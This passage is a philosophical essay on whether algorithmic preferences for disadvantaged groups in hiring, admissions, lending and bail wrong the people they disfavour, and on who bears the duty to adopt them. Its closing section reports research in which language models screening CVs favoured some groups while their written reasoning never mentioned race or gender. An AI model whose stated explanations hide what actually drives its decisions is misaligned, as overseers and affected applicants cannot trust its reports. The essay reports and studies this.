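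A different objection appeals to desert. Suppose that, after years of training, Dee would now do the job better than the others. Defenders of merit say the job should go to her because of what she has made of herself, and that how Ana or Carl is doing has no bearing on what Dee deserves. They can condemn nepotism and prejudice, which Nozick's view allows, and have often done so on behalf of disadvantaged applicants. They can also support some adjustments. If Ben matches Dee's exam results after attending a much worse school, he may have shown more ability or effort, and a good measure of merit should account for this. But they reject choosing a less deserving candidate to make society more equal.

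Egalitarians answer that merit is partly a product of existing inequality. Sandra Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out*, argues that the deep problem with risk assessment is prediction itself, because all prediction uses the past to guess the future, and America's past is racially unequal. Merit also depends on what employers choose to value, as in Kasy's promotion case. Eidelson, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, uses "merit" for the qualities that serve the purpose of a position. Someone who accepts that definition can think a hospital should hire the best surgeon for its patients' sake without thinking the surgeon deserves the job.

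The answer is weaker against claims based on effort. Dee may have been lucky in her schools and her talents, but she also worked, and many people think this entitles her to some of the reward. Parfit suggests that the most important question in the debate may be whether effort can justify unequal rewards from unequal talents. Rawls and Nagel think it cannot.

Parfit points out that, even if they are right, an inequality can lack a justification without our having to remove it. If Dee does not deserve her advantages, she has no principled objection to redistribution for a good reason, but that reason has to be something other than her not deserving them. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total benefit, could agree that Dee's talents are pure luck and still give her the job because she would do it best.

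## Whether the preference wrongs those it disfavours

A good reason to reduce inequality does not justify every means of doing so. In The New York Review of Books in 1976, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a law school that picks a few middle-class students by lot and charges them double tuition to fund scholarships for the poor. The school makes opportunities more equal, but it violates the rights of the students who pay. John, the white applicant whom the university rejected in Kasy's example, can make a similar complaint. He can agree that society is too unequal and that admitting more minority students would help, but deny that the university may use his place to do it.

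### Two senses of discrimination

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes a neutral sense of the word, in which to discriminate against people is to disadvantage them because of a trait they have. Suppose John's predicted grades were just below the university's general cutoff and above its cutoff for minority applicants. He would have got in if he had belonged to a minority, so the university discriminated against him in this sense. This is true even if he ends up happier elsewhere, because he still lost this place. Wrongful discrimination is the narrower category of differential treatment by group that wrongs the people it disfavours.

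Some philosophers define discrimination so that only members of disadvantaged groups can suffer it, which means that John has not. Others require only that the trait be socially salient, meaning that it affects how people treat each other in many areas of life, as race does and eye colour does not. Choosing between these definitions cannot settle John's complaint, because even if he has not suffered discrimination, he can say that the university wronged him in some other way. Eidelson warns that people who narrow the definition to exclude acts they find acceptable may introduce unexamined moral assumptions.

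In *The AI Fairness Myth*, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) answer the charge of reverse discrimination by arguing that preferential treatment is needed to correct the bias that algorithms otherwise inherit from historical data. This reply is insufficient because a measure can correct one injustice and commit another, as the double tuition does.

The philosopher Lisa Newton argued in 1973 that favouring women and Black people repeats the injustice of the segregation laws, because both violate the equality of citizens. Virginia Black, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Affirmative Action*, argued in 1974 that if firing someone for being Black is unjust, hiring someone for being Black is equally unjust. Both writers assume that race is irrelevant in the same way whether a decision favours or disfavours Black people. But as *The Morality of Preferential Treatment* (1984)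 points out, no one thinks the law should treat people identically whatever their age or profession. Equality requires treating people the same when they are alike in relevant respects, and deciding which respects are relevant already requires a judgement about what is just.

The legal scholar Peters (2000), in *Outcomes, Reasons, and Equality*, doubts that two people's likeness is a reason to treat them equally. He imagines a parent who lets Emily have chocolate cake and then regrets it. Her brother Andy, who has an equal claim to dessert, asks for some too. The parent may give in to keep the peace, but Peters denies that Emily's slice is in itself a reason to repeat the mistake. The auditor in John's case found that the university treated applicants with the same predicted grades differently, but if Peters is right, the auditor still has to explain what was wrong with that.

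### The rejected applicant's complaint

John's complaint is most persuasive when it combines three claims:

1. He did nothing to cause the disadvantages that minority applicants face.
2. The university rejected him because of his group, and not because of anything he is or has done.
3. Reducing racial inequality is a debt that society owes, and the university has made him pay it.

Defenders of preferences can accept that John is innocent and still argue that he may hold an advantage that a just society would not have given him. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended preferential hiring in 1973 as redress for past exclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action*, critics including Robert Simon, George Sher and Alan Goldman replied that such preferences burden young white men, who are the least likely to be responsible for past wrongs. Mary Anne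 Warren answered that men who lose jobs to a preference have probably gained, or will gain, from sexism in other ways. James Rachels argued that some white applicants have better qualifications only because they never faced the obstacles that their Black competitors did.

Sher's objection to this defence is that a blanket preference cannot match each person's history. Suppose racial advantage adds an average of 5 points to white applicants' test scores, and a university lowers its minority cutoff by 5 points to compensate. This adjustment is right on average but may be wrong for almost everyone. A white applicant who gained 10 points from that advantage is still 5 points ahead, while one who gained nothing is now 5 points behind.

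Dworkin replies that applicants with low test scores are innocent too, and universities turn them away because they think the community benefits from having able graduates. This reply does not depend on what anyone gained. In a second essay in The New York Review of Books, in 1977, he compared rejected white applicants to shopkeepers who fail when a better road takes their customers elsewhere. Their loss is regrettable, but it does not show that anyone blamed them or violated their rights.

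That essay was about Allan Bakke, a white applicant to the medical school at Davis, California, which kept 16 of its 100 places for disadvantaged minorities. Bakke's supporters said he had a right to be judged as an individual. Other admissions rules also judge people by generalisations about groups. Dworkin pointed out that Davis refused to interview applicants whose college grades fell below a set average, though some of them would have made better doctors than some applicants above it. Two other medical schools had rejected Bakke for being 33.

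An algorithm can only judge people by statistics about others, because the merit it predicts for an applicant is the average merit of people with the same features. If judging people this way wrongs them, then selection on predicted merit wrongs every applicant. Lakisha has a stronger claim to this complaint than John, since the company in the promotion case rated her as likely to have children based on what other people had done, while a lower cutoff for minority applicants implies no such guess about John.

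John might say that a school selecting by grades at least rewards something he could work for. Dworkin answers that nobody chooses their intelligence or their age either. Dworkin is right about intelligence, but grades also reflect effort, and John may have spent years working towards a standard that the university then changed. A university could answer much of this complaint by announcing its cutoffs well in advance.

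The complaint that a preference burdens those it disfavours is the hardest to answer. Suppose 1,000 white applicants compete for 100 places, and a preference cuts the number of places they win from 98 to 84. Each applicant's chance falls, on average, from 9.8% to 8.4%. Of the 916 who are rejected, 902 would have been rejected anyway, so the whole burden falls on the other 14. Many more than 14 will blame the preference for their rejection, and Davis itself could not say whether Bakke had lost a place to its preference.

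Dworkin's explanation of the double tuition case provides a test, which is whether the burden could have been shared. The law school wrongs the students it charges double because it could have raised the same money by charging everyone who could afford it a little more. He argues that the burden of allocating university places cannot be spread in this way, and a rejection indeed cannot be divided among applicants.

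Employers have more choice. One reader replied to Dworkin in a letter to The New York Review of Books after applying to run an Africana studies programme. The reader had worked in the field for 14 years, and learned five weeks after applying that the university would interview only Black candidates. The letter objected that supporters of such preferences dismiss the people they exclude as "necessary casualties", and proposed that employers review all posts, senior as well as junior. This is a good objection by Dworkin's own standard. If professors hired under the old rules keep their jobs, newcomers bear the burden of correcting an inequality from which their seniors are more likely to have gained.

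### Equal treatment and treatment as an equal

Dworkin developed his general answer through the case of Marco DeFunis, whom the University of Washington's law school rejected although it would have accepted a minority applicant with his record. He distinguishes the right to equal treatment, which is a right to the same share of something as everyone else, such as one vote, from the right to treatment as an equal, which is a right to the same respect and concern. If a disease is killing one of a parent's children and only making the other uncomfortable, and one dose of medicine is left, tossing a coin for it would give the children equal treatment but would not show them equal concern.

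DeFunis had no right to an equal share of law school places, because most people never get a place. He did have a right to have the school give his interests as much weight as anyone else's when it chose its admissions standards. The school may do that and still decide against him, as long as the gain to the community is greater than the loss and no policy without a comparable disadvantage would achieve roughly the same gain.

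This seems to allow too much. In 1946 the University of Texas refused to admit a Black applicant named Sweatt to its law school. Unprejudiced officials could have argued that training white lawyers would do more for the state's economy because Texan firms would not hire Black ones. Dworkin replies by distinguishing people's preferences about their own lives from their "external" preferences about what others should have. The economic argument against Sweatt works only because clients and firms looked down on Black lawyers. A school that acts on such an argument makes an applicant's chances depend on other people's contempt for him, and so fails to treat him as an equal. The argument that preferential admission makes society more equal, and therefore more just, does not rely on anyone's contempt for DeFunis.

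Dworkin's reply also counts against some kinds of merit. Suppose a shop uses an algorithm to hire the salespeople with the highest predicted sales, and prejudiced customers buy 10% less from Black staff than from equally skilled white staff. The algorithm will learn this and rate Black applicants lower. If the employer adds the 10% back, applicants with the same predicted sales will have different chances of being hired, which is unequal treatment. But by Dworkin's reasoning, white applicants have a weaker complaint about the adjustment than Black applicants would have without it.

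The philosopher Carl Cohen rejected all such distinctions, holding that no public benefit should depend on race, however important the objective. His rule has a practical advantage, because people who discriminate are often convinced that they have good reasons. A president of Harvard once defended a quota on Jewish students by saying that the university aimed to produce well-rounded leaders. Dworkin objects that a flat ban gives up a chance to attack an injustice that is certain in order to guard against abuses that are only speculative. But he concedes that a preference is not certain to succeed, so his case against Cohen depends partly on evidence about effects.

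Goldman took a middle view. He argued that rational people choosing principles for their society would agree to give positions to the most competent, because this rewards productive effort and benefits everyone. On this view, passing over the best candidate is normally wrong. But where people have had unequal opportunities, the rule can compound injustice, so Goldman allowed temporary violations that would make its results fairer once employers returned to following it.

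The earlier example based on Coate and Loury's model shows how hard that condition is to meet. When the preference ends, the disadvantaged group becomes more qualified in a firm where bad recruits cost little, but loses its gains in a firm where they cost more. By Goldman's standard, the preference is justified in the first firm but wrongs better-qualified applicants in the second, and managers might not know in advance which kind of firm they run.

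### Disrespect, demeaning messages and harm

Philosophers mostly explain the wrongness of discrimination by disrespect, harm or unequal social relations. Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, finds that each account explains algorithmic discrimination less well than it explains ordinary cases, and he doubts that any single account will succeed. A preference that looks acceptable on one account may therefore still be wrong.

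Eidelson (2015) holds that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it disrespects the personhood of those it disfavours. On his account, decision-makers show this disrespect when they unjustifiably give someone's interests less weight than other people's. Human decision-makers can hide how they weigh people's interests, but an algorithm's objective makes the weights explicit.

Suppose an employer's algorithm maximises the average outcome minus k times the gap between the averages of two equal-sized groups. A gain of one unit then counts for 1 + 2k if it goes to a member of the disadvantaged group and 1 − 2k if it goes to anyone else. At k = 0.25, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, so Carl counts a third as much as Ben, although Carl is worse off. If k is above 0.5, a gain to Carl lowers the algorithm's score. It is hard to see how an employer using such an objective could show Carl equal concern.

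The employer can hire Ben without treating Carl as someone who matters less. One way would be to give more weight to the interests of people who are worse off, whatever their group, though Ben would then need to gain more from the job than Carl. Another is to rely on Eidelson's later argument about patterned inequality. The employer would give Ben's and Carl's own interests their full weight, and choose Ben because his success would help other people by weakening a harmful stereotype.

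Hellman thinks discrimination is wrong when it demeans. Whether an act demeans depends on what it conventionally expresses and on whether the person doing it has power over the other. The university has power over John, but a lower cutoff for minority applicants hardly expresses contempt for white people. As Dworkin notes, such programmes presuppose that many people still wrongly think white people are superior.

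DeFunis is a harder case because he was Jewish. The law school counted him as part of the majority, although Jewish students had once faced quotas that limited their admission. Dworkin accepts that people like DeFunis may feel that comfortable liberals are sacrificing one minority for another, but he denies that feeling insulted is enough to show an injustice. On Hellman's account, however, a group's history helps determine what an act expresses. A preference may therefore demean members of a group with its own history of exclusion even if it does not demean John.

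Critics of Hellman's account doubt that conventional meaning matters in itself. If a tourist unknowingly uses a slur and hurts no one, it is unclear whether the tourist has wronged anybody. A demeaning message may matter only because of the harm it does or the attitude behind it.

Lippert-Rasmussen has defended a harm-based account of wrongful discrimination that treats harm to people who are already badly off as worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this seems to imply that discrimination against advantaged groups cannot be wrongful. But that follows only if the individuals who lose are well off themselves. With the square-root weights from the previous section, the job is worth most to Ana, followed by Carl, Ben and Dee. Dee therefore has little to complain of if Ben gets the job, and Carl has little to complain of if Ana does. If Ben gets it ahead of Carl, however,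 the preference does more weighted harm than good.

Harm alone cannot explain every case of wrongful discrimination. Suppose an employer fires a woman out of contempt for women, but nobody learns his motive and she quickly finds a better-paid job. She ends up no worse off, yet most people would say that he wronged her. Harm also does not easily explain why discrimination by a single employer is wrong when it makes no noticeable difference to inequality in society.

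Sophia Moreau combines several accounts of why discrimination is wrong. She thinks it wrongs people by failing to treat them as equals, whether by keeping their group in a subordinate position, making them constantly weigh the disadvantages of belonging to that group, or denying them a "basic good", something they need to be, and be seen as, full members of society.

A place at one selective university is probably not a basic good for John, who can study elsewhere. Access to paid work is more likely to be one. Moreau's account therefore explains why it would be wrong to exclude the whole advantaged group from work, even if that would make outcomes equal. The measures of inequality could not set this limit on preferences.

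### Poor applicants who lose and rich applicants who gain

Carl has the strongest complaint of anyone who might lose to a preference. Cohen thought it ironic that preferences go to the members of minority groups who are least likely to deserve them. Bengtson, in *Affirmative Action without Competition*, describes two mismatches behind this objection. The benefits go to people who were already in a position to apply for good jobs and universities, and some of those who lose out, such as a poor white man from Appalachia, may have suffered comparable disadvantages.

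Carl and Ben would do the job equally well, so Carl cannot complain that the employer ignored merit. Thomson confined her main argument to equally qualified candidates largely for this reason. Carl's complaint is that he needed the job more. The employer can answer that Ben's success would do more to weaken a pattern that harms many people, and Carl might accept this if the job were prominent, such as running a school. If it were a night shift in a warehouse, few people would notice Ben's success, and the employer would have little except the group averages to justify the choice to Carl.

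Ben's wealth does not make every preference for him wrong. If he competes with Dee, who is richer still, the loss falls on someone better able to bear it. A rule based only on group membership cannot distinguish Dee from Carl.

### Goods that people do not compete for

The cases so far have involved what Bengtson calls competitive goods, where improving one person's chances of getting the good reduces another's. Jobs and university places are usually competitive. His main example of a non-competitive good is early parole, because a board can release a Black prisoner sooner without keeping a white prisoner in prison longer.

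Several objections to preferential treatment are weaker for parole. The philosopher Sidney Hook argued that hiring one candidate because of race necessarily means refusing another because of race, but a decision to grant parole refuses nobody else, so no better-qualified rival loses out. And since the people who benefit are in prison, they are probably among the worst off in their group, whereas preferences at elite universities are less well matched to disadvantage.

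A white prisoner might still say that he has a right to the same access to parole as everyone else, and that the preference gives him less. Bengtson replies that access was already unequal, because injustice had made minority prisoners' chances unfairly low. This answers the objection only until the preference makes access equal. Suppose equally suitable prisoners have a 50% chance of parole if they are white and a 40% chance if they are Black. Raising Black prisoners' chance to 50% removes an unfairness, but raising it to 60% gives white prisoners less than equal access.

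Bengtson also concedes that parole can become competitive in practice if there are too few parole officers, though he thinks a preference might affect when prisoners apply more than how often they apply. He suggests treating competition as a matter of degree. During a shortage, for example, nurses barely compete for jobs, but filling vacancies through a preference may still keep other nurses' wages down.

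The argument that preferences equalise chances is also weaker without competition, because equal chances matter most when people compete with each other. Bengtson therefore suggests giving better opportunities to those who need them most, or making sure that everyone has a good enough chance, instead of aiming for equal chances.

The COMPAS simulation seems to concern a non-competitive good, since releasing one defendant doesn't require jailing another. Yet the simulated preference kept white defendants in jail longer, and Black defendants gained nothing from the extra days. The students who paid double tuition, by contrast, funded other students' scholarships. The extra jail time clearly wrongs the white defendants by Dworkin's test, because the court could have helped Black defendants just as much without it.

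Lowering only Black defendants' scores would harm no defendant, but it could leave other people worse off. The simulation estimates that the court would impose 3,900 fewer days of detention for every 1,000 Black defendants. If half of those released are rearrested within two years, with the arrests spread evenly over that period, that means roughly three more arrests, some for crimes with victims. This estimate is crude and ignores any effect of jail on later offending. Still, it shows that the harm is small but not zero, and that it falls on people who have no part in the case. If the county always keeps its jail full, there is a further harm, because another defendant will be held in each vacated bed.

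White defendants also have a complaint that rejected job applicants lack. An employer does not owe anyone a job, but a state that jails people before trial has to justify it, usually by pointing to the danger they pose. If the state releases a Black defendant and holds a white defendant who is equally dangerous, the white defendant can ask why that much danger calls for jail in his case. Peters's story about the cake does not answer this question, because the white defendant is citing the other defendant's release as evidence that the court did not need to jail him, rather than asking it to repeat a mistake.

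### Accurate scores and different cutoffs

One possible answer is that the two defendants are not alike, because police arrest Black people more readily and the score overstates the danger Black defendants pose. Adjusting the score would then correct an error. However, Kasy and Abebe's simulation moves every score by a point whether or not it was wrong, so it is open to Hedden's objection that a score must mean the same thing for every group.

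Suppose the original scores are accurate, with these invented chances of reoffending. A score of 5 or more counts as high.

| Original score | Chance of reoffending | Adjusted score, Black defendant | Adjusted score, white defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 3 | 5 (high) |
| 5 | 50% | 4 | 6 (high) |
| 6 | 60% | 5 (high) | 7 (high) |

After the adjustment, a score of 5 means a 60% chance of reoffending for a Black defendant and a 40% chance for a white one. But the court could make the same decisions with the original scores by treating Black defendants as high risk from 6 upwards and white defendants from 4 upwards. Each score would keep its original meaning. Hedden's requirement concerns what the scores mean, so it is a reason not to hide a preference inside a score, but it does not rule out the preference itself.

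Keeping the scores accurate has practical advantages. An official who uses them for another purpose, such as deciding who gets drug treatment, will not be misled, and anyone can see how large the preference is. Dworkin made a related point about university admissions. He accepted that standard tests might measure some applicants' ability poorly, but called it devious for a university to adjust minority applicants' marks just to admit more of them.

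Lily Hu doubts that scores can mean the same thing for everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that a score calibrated for Black and white people will not be calibrated for every other group they belong to unless it predicts perfectly. A score of 5 might mean a 50% chance of the predicted outcome for both races, but 60% for the young and 40% for the old. This weakens the claim that accurate scores treat everyone alike, though it does not justify making them less accurate by race.

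Accurate scores also leave the white defendant's question unanswered. In the table, he goes to jail with a 40% chance of reoffending, while a Black defendant with a 50% chance goes free. Robert Long's view of fairness could justify different cutoffs in some cases. He argues that fairness requires giving the harm from errors equal weight for each group, and that the cutoffs should differ if the harm does.

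Let H be the harm done by releasing someone who reoffends, and D the harm done by jailing someone who would not have. If p is the chance of reoffending, jail does more good than harm when p · H is greater than (1 − p) · D, which means

$$p > \frac{D}{D+H}$$

If wrongful detention harms a defendant (D) as much as wrongful release harms others (H), the cutoff is 50%. If jail would also make the defendant lose a job and a home, so that D is 1.5 times H, the cutoff rises to 60%. A court can therefore use two cutoffs and still show the same concern for everyone, which Dworkin calls treatment as an equal. But this argument applies to anyone who would lose a job and a home, including a poor white defendant, and a court can usually find out whether a defendant has a job. A 40% cutoff for white defendants would be justified only if wrongful detention did them just two thirds as much harm as wrongful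 release does to others, and nothing in the simulation suggests that.

### Whether it is a wrong at all

A compensatory preference is discrimination in the neutral sense, so the dispute is over whether it is justified or is a wrong outweighed by its benefits. The answer affects what is owed to the people it disfavours. If the university has not wronged John, it owes him the sympathy due to any disappointed applicant, as Dworkin says of Bakke. If it has wronged him for the sake of something more important, it probably owes him an explanation and some attempt to make up for his loss.

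Nagel's *Equal Treatment and Compensatory Discrimination* (1973) argues that preferences are not seriously unjust, because the system they depart from is already unjust. He thought it indefensible to tie economic rewards so closely to credentials. This weakens John's claim to a place that he would have won under that system. It is a weaker answer to Carl, who has gained little from the system and loses to someone who has gained more from it. Nagel's argument supports permitting preferences, but he denied that justice requires them.

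For John, "justified" is the better description, as long as the preference is limited, the university has counted his interests fully, and it could not have achieved much the same result with a smaller or more widely shared burden. So nobody can settle whether he has been wronged without knowing what else the university or the state could have done. Choosing Ben over Carl for a job in which Ben's success would help few others is a wrong, though probably a small one, and large enough benefits elsewhere might outweigh it. The extra days in jail are a serious wrong. They help no Black defendant, so only someone who values a smaller gap for its own sake could see anything that counts in their favour.

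## Who would have the duty

Even if a preference could reduce an unjust inequality without wronging anyone, it would not follow that a bank or an employer must adopt it. People can agree that somebody should relieve poverty in a town but disagree about whether the council, the local bank or each resident should do it. Under the fourth premise, the duty to reduce the inequality falls on whoever sets the decision rule, whereas Rawls would mostly have assigned it to somebody else.

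### Institutions and individual choices

Rawls (1978), in *The Basic Structure as Subject*, called the "basic structure" of society the first subject of justice. He meant the way the major institutions fit together, assign rights and duties, and divide the advantages of cooperation. These institutions include the constitution, property law, the organisation of the economy and the family. Hodgson (2012), in *Why the Basic Structure?*, explains that, on this view, individuals meet the demands of justice by obeying the rules of a just system and helping to sustain it. They need not also try to benefit the worst off in every choice they make. Rawls wrote that the difference principle does not apply "to the decisions of individuals and associations", which include banks.

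The restriction leaves people free to pursue their own plans while laws and taxes regulate the overall result. It also reflects how deeply the basic structure shapes people's prospects from birth. Rawls thought different principles apply to different subjects outside that structure, so a bank could have a duty to deal honestly and without prejudice, but no duty to make the worst off as well off as possible.

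The philosopher G. A. Cohen rejected the restriction in *Where the Action Is* (1997). Suppose a surgeon would be willing to work for 60 but holds out for 100. The worst-off people have 15 if she refuses to work, 20 if she works for 100, and 25 if she works for 60. A government that cannot force her to work should pay the 100, and the difference principle permits the resulting inequality because the worst off gain from it. Cohen objected that the inequality is necessary only because the surgeon insists on it, and that she would accept 60 if she believed in the principle herself.

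Cohen also asked why the restriction stops where it does. If the basic structure matters because the state enforces it, the family does not clearly belong to it, although Rawls included it. If it matters because of its profound effects on people's lives, widespread habits such as holding out for high pay have such effects too.

Hodgson defends Rawls with a different criterion. He thinks justice is mainly concerned with whatever controls people's ability to form and pursue a plan of life, not with whatever changes their income most. On his view, a sexist culture can have this control, but high earners' pay demands do not in a society with just institutions. He concedes that such demands are more likely to have it in an unjust society, where people at the bottom are highly vulnerable. He also thinks a multinational company's effect on the world's poorest people can be a primary concern of justice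 even if its effect on French citizens is not.

### A lender, an agency and a vendor

In the earlier lending example, a loan with a 75% chance of repayment helped the borrower but lost the bank 0.5 units on average. On Rawls's view, a bank that refuses such loans does nothing unjust as long as it obeys fair laws, and a legislature that wants more of them can pay for them.

Cohen's argument applies to the bank's owners, who may say they cannot afford the loans when they are only unwilling to make them. On the same figures, 10,000 loans with a 90% chance of repayment earn 4,000 units, and 1,000 loans with a 75% chance lose 500, so the owners would give up an eighth of their profit by making the riskier loans. That seems reasonable to ask of people who say they believe in equality. It is less reasonable if competitors refuse the same loans and use the savings to attract the bank's best customers,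 since the bank may then be unable to keep lending to anybody.

A public agency that allocates housing or benefits is part of the basic structure, so restricting principles of justice to that structure does not exempt it. Iason Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, argues that egalitarian norms apply to AI systems used there. He says the systems must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst off. But the difference principle applies to institutions taken together. A legislature might give poor families priority for housing but not in the processing of tax returns. A housing official who privately added a further preference would override the legislature's decision. The duty therefore falls mainly on the people who write the agency's rules.

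It is harder to say what duty a vendor has when many employers use its model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, note that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from a single firm, Workday. Suppose a woman applies to ten employers, each of which judges her independently and has a 30% chance of inviting her to an interview. Her chance of at least one interview is 97%. If all ten rely on the same model with the same settings, they all make the same decision about her, and her chance falls to 30%. The vendor then largely controls whether she can work in her field, even though no employer has become stricter.

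Such a vendor starts to look like part of the basic structure by Hodgson's criterion, even though nobody set it up as a public institution. This is a good argument for public rules on what its model may do, but a weaker one for letting the vendor add a preference on its own initiative, because the preference would apply at every client, including those where the favoured group is already doing well.

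### Why separate preferences may not add up

Some computer scientists have tried to build the difference principle into individual algorithms, in the hope that a society full of such algorithms would satisfy the principle too. Franke challenged that hope in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle* (2024). A reply to Franke, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), agrees that applying the principle locally is not enough to make a society fair.

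Suppose a town has two training schemes, one at a hospital and one at a shipyard, and two trainees, Rosa and Tom. Each scheme can teach both of them the basics, which is worth 1 unit to each, or train one of them fully, which is worth 5 units to that person and nothing to the other. If each scheme follows the difference principle, it teaches both the basics, because the worse-off trainee then gets 1 unit instead of 0. Rosa and Tom end up with 2 units each, whereas they would have 5 each if the hospital had fully trained Rosa and the shipyard had fully trained Tom.

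Preferences for a group can also overshoot. Suppose two groups of equal size have average outcomes 1 unit apart, which adds 0.25 to the overall variance, and each of twenty large employers could adopt a preference that narrows the gap by 0.1. One employer acting alone would reduce the gap's contribution to the variance to about 0.20. Ten would close the gap, but all twenty would reverse it, leaving the other group 1 unit behind and the variance as high as before.

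Kasy and Abebe's auditing method would not detect this, because it estimates the effect of a small change from the present distribution. If twenty auditors used it separately, each would report a fall of 0.05 in the variance. Those falls would add up to 1, which is four times the variance there was to remove.

In other cases the preferences achieve nothing. Suppose ten engineers from the disadvantaged group are looking for jobs, and all of them would find one anyway. A preference at one firm raises the number it hires from three to six, so another firm hires four instead of seven. The first firm can report progress even though no additional engineer has a job. An audit that assumed the first firm's recruits would otherwise be unemployed would get Y⁰ wrong, because what people would have without this job depends on other firms' hiring.

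In *Fairness and Aggregation*, Paseau and Saunders (2015) make the general point that two unfair distributions can cancel out, and that two fair distributions can add up to an unfair one. Someone who looks only at single decisions may therefore reach a different verdict from someone who looks at the total.

All this favours giving the duty to a body that can see the total and adjust it, such as a legislature or a regulator. But it does not excuse every firm from acting before such a body does. If only two of the twenty employers have a preference, the gap is still 0.8, so the risk of overshooting gives a third employer little reason to refuse to help.

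### Whether anyone authorised the firm

Another objection is that nobody gave a firm the authority to redistribute. A bank that charges its safest customers more to pay for loans to a disadvantaged group redistributes money much as a tax does. But a rejected applicant cannot vote out the bank's board the way voters can remove a government that taxes them unfairly. The economist Milton Friedman made a more general version of this objection in 1970, when he compared executives who spend a company's money on social aims to officials who levy taxes and decide how to spend them. Disagreement about justice makes the objection more serious. If Kasy is right that judgements about society as a whole have no objective foundations, it is hard to see why a bank's directors should impose theirs on its customers.

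The usual reply is that no decision rule is neutral. An employer that selects on predicted merit also decides who will have an income, and it favours people whose schools and families gave them the qualities it looks for. Applicants did not vote for that rule either. If employers had always filled jobs by lottery, the first to select on merit would seem to be redistributing jobs to the talented.

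This reply shows that selection on merit needs a justification, but it does not justify a preference. If the absence of a neutral rule let firms choose any rule they liked, they could just as well favour the group that is already ahead. Selection on merit also has some public authority, because legislatures let firms pursue profit within limits that legislatures can change. A preference can gain the same authority if lawmakers permit it and the firm announces it. The legitimacy objection is therefore much stronger against a secret preference than against a public one.

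The objection also does little to weaken Hellman's duty not to compound injustice. An employer that stops holding the effects of childhood abuse against applicants is limiting its own conduct, and it doesn't need a mandate to redistribute for that.

Supporters of a preference for disadvantaged groups have a better argument when institutions have failed for decades. Rawls could leave firms free to pursue their own aims because he assumed that the basic structure would secure justice. If it does not, a firm cannot use it as an excuse. If a council leaves an icy road untreated, a neighbour who sees somebody fall should help, but does not have to grit the whole town. Similarly, a firm in an unjust society may have a reason to adopt a modest preference, and a duty not to lobby against reform, without having to correct the whole inequality.

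### Who chooses the objective

Kasy and Abebe's second proposal is to ask who chooses an algorithm's objective. They connect this to ownership, since whoever owns the data and software receives the income from them and controls what they are for. They argue that this pattern of ownership results from history and political choices, and that people could change it.

To study power with data, they work backwards from decisions. Imagine a planner who gives each person a welfare weight ω and selects a person whenever the weighted gain exceeds the cost c. If somebody with features x gets a positive decision, the planner's weight for them must satisfy

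$$\omega(x) > \frac{c}{E[Y^1 - Y^0 \mid X = x]}$$

If the decision is a refusal, the inequality runs the other way. If the planner leaves the decision to a lottery, the two sides are equal. With a cost of 1, the weights come out as follows:

| Gain from a positive decision | Decision | Implied welfare weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Selected | Above 2 |
| 1 | Lottery | Exactly 1 |
| 2 | Refused | Below 0.5 |

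An employer that selects the person who gains 0.5 over the person who gains 2 acts like a planner who values a unit of benefit to the first more than four times as much as a unit to the second.

An employer that maximises profit selects people whose predicted merit m(x) exceeds c, without having to consider anyone's gain. Its decisions are the same as those of a planner who weights each person by predicted merit divided by gain. A well-off applicant with a predicted merit of 1.2 who gains 0.5 has a weight of 2.4. A poor applicant with a predicted merit of 0.8 who gains 2 has a weight of 0.4. If two applicants have equal predicted merit, the one who would gain more from the job gets the lower weight.

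This method helps show whose interests a rule serves, especially when its owner calls it neutral. But the numbers are rough. Except in a lottery, they are only upper or lower limits, and doubling the assumed cost doubles them all, although the ratios between them stay the same. An auditor also has to know how much each person would gain, which the COMPAS simulation could not credibly estimate. The method can also misidentify whose interests a decision serves. If a hospital hires an excellent surgeon who gains little from the job, the surgeon gets a high weight, even though the hospital chose her for the sake of its patients.

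The weights, which Kasy and Abebe call "one measure" of people's effective social power, show how far decisions serve people's interests, which is different from how much control people have. A much-loved child has a high weight in her parents' decisions but no authority over them. The owner who picks the objective is not among the applicants and so has no weight at all. The weights describe the results of power, and finding out who holds it means looking at contracts, ownership and law.

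In *The Means of Prediction* (2025), Kasy argues that the main conflict over AI is between the people who control it and everybody else, and that control depends on data, computing power, expertise and energy. He wants the people affected by AI systems to have democratic control over what those systems maximise.

Democratic control would answer the legitimacy objection, and a public body could also watch for preferences that overshoot or cancel out. But democratic control might not produce a preference for disadvantaged groups. California voters banned affirmative action by popular vote, and a group that makes up a tenth of the electorate can lose every vote on its own treatment. Someone who thinks justice requires a preference must then say whether it still does after a fair vote against it. Given his doubts about objective foundations, Kasy could hardly say that the majority was mistaken.

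### Preferences that nobody chose

Some employers may already use systems that favour disadvantaged groups without knowing it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models, the systems behind chatbots, to screen CVs that were identical except for signs of race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. In simple tests the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, consistently favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

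Karvonen and Marks suspected that the gap came from language about diversity on the careers page of Meta, one of the companies they used, but the gap persisted after they removed that language. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the cause either. In one test, they examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent group changed, and its explanations never mentioned race or gender.

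Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026, giving each 24,024 pairs of CVs that differed only in the candidate's name. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black-sounding names, by between 0.4 and 3 points, and the other four showed no clear difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align their models with human values reversed the bias. If so, the developers chose the training, but there is no sign that anyone intended a preference of this size.

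Implied weights are a limited measure of power. By that measure, Black applicants now have more power than equally qualified white applicants at any firm that uses one of these nine models, even though the Black applicants control nothing there.

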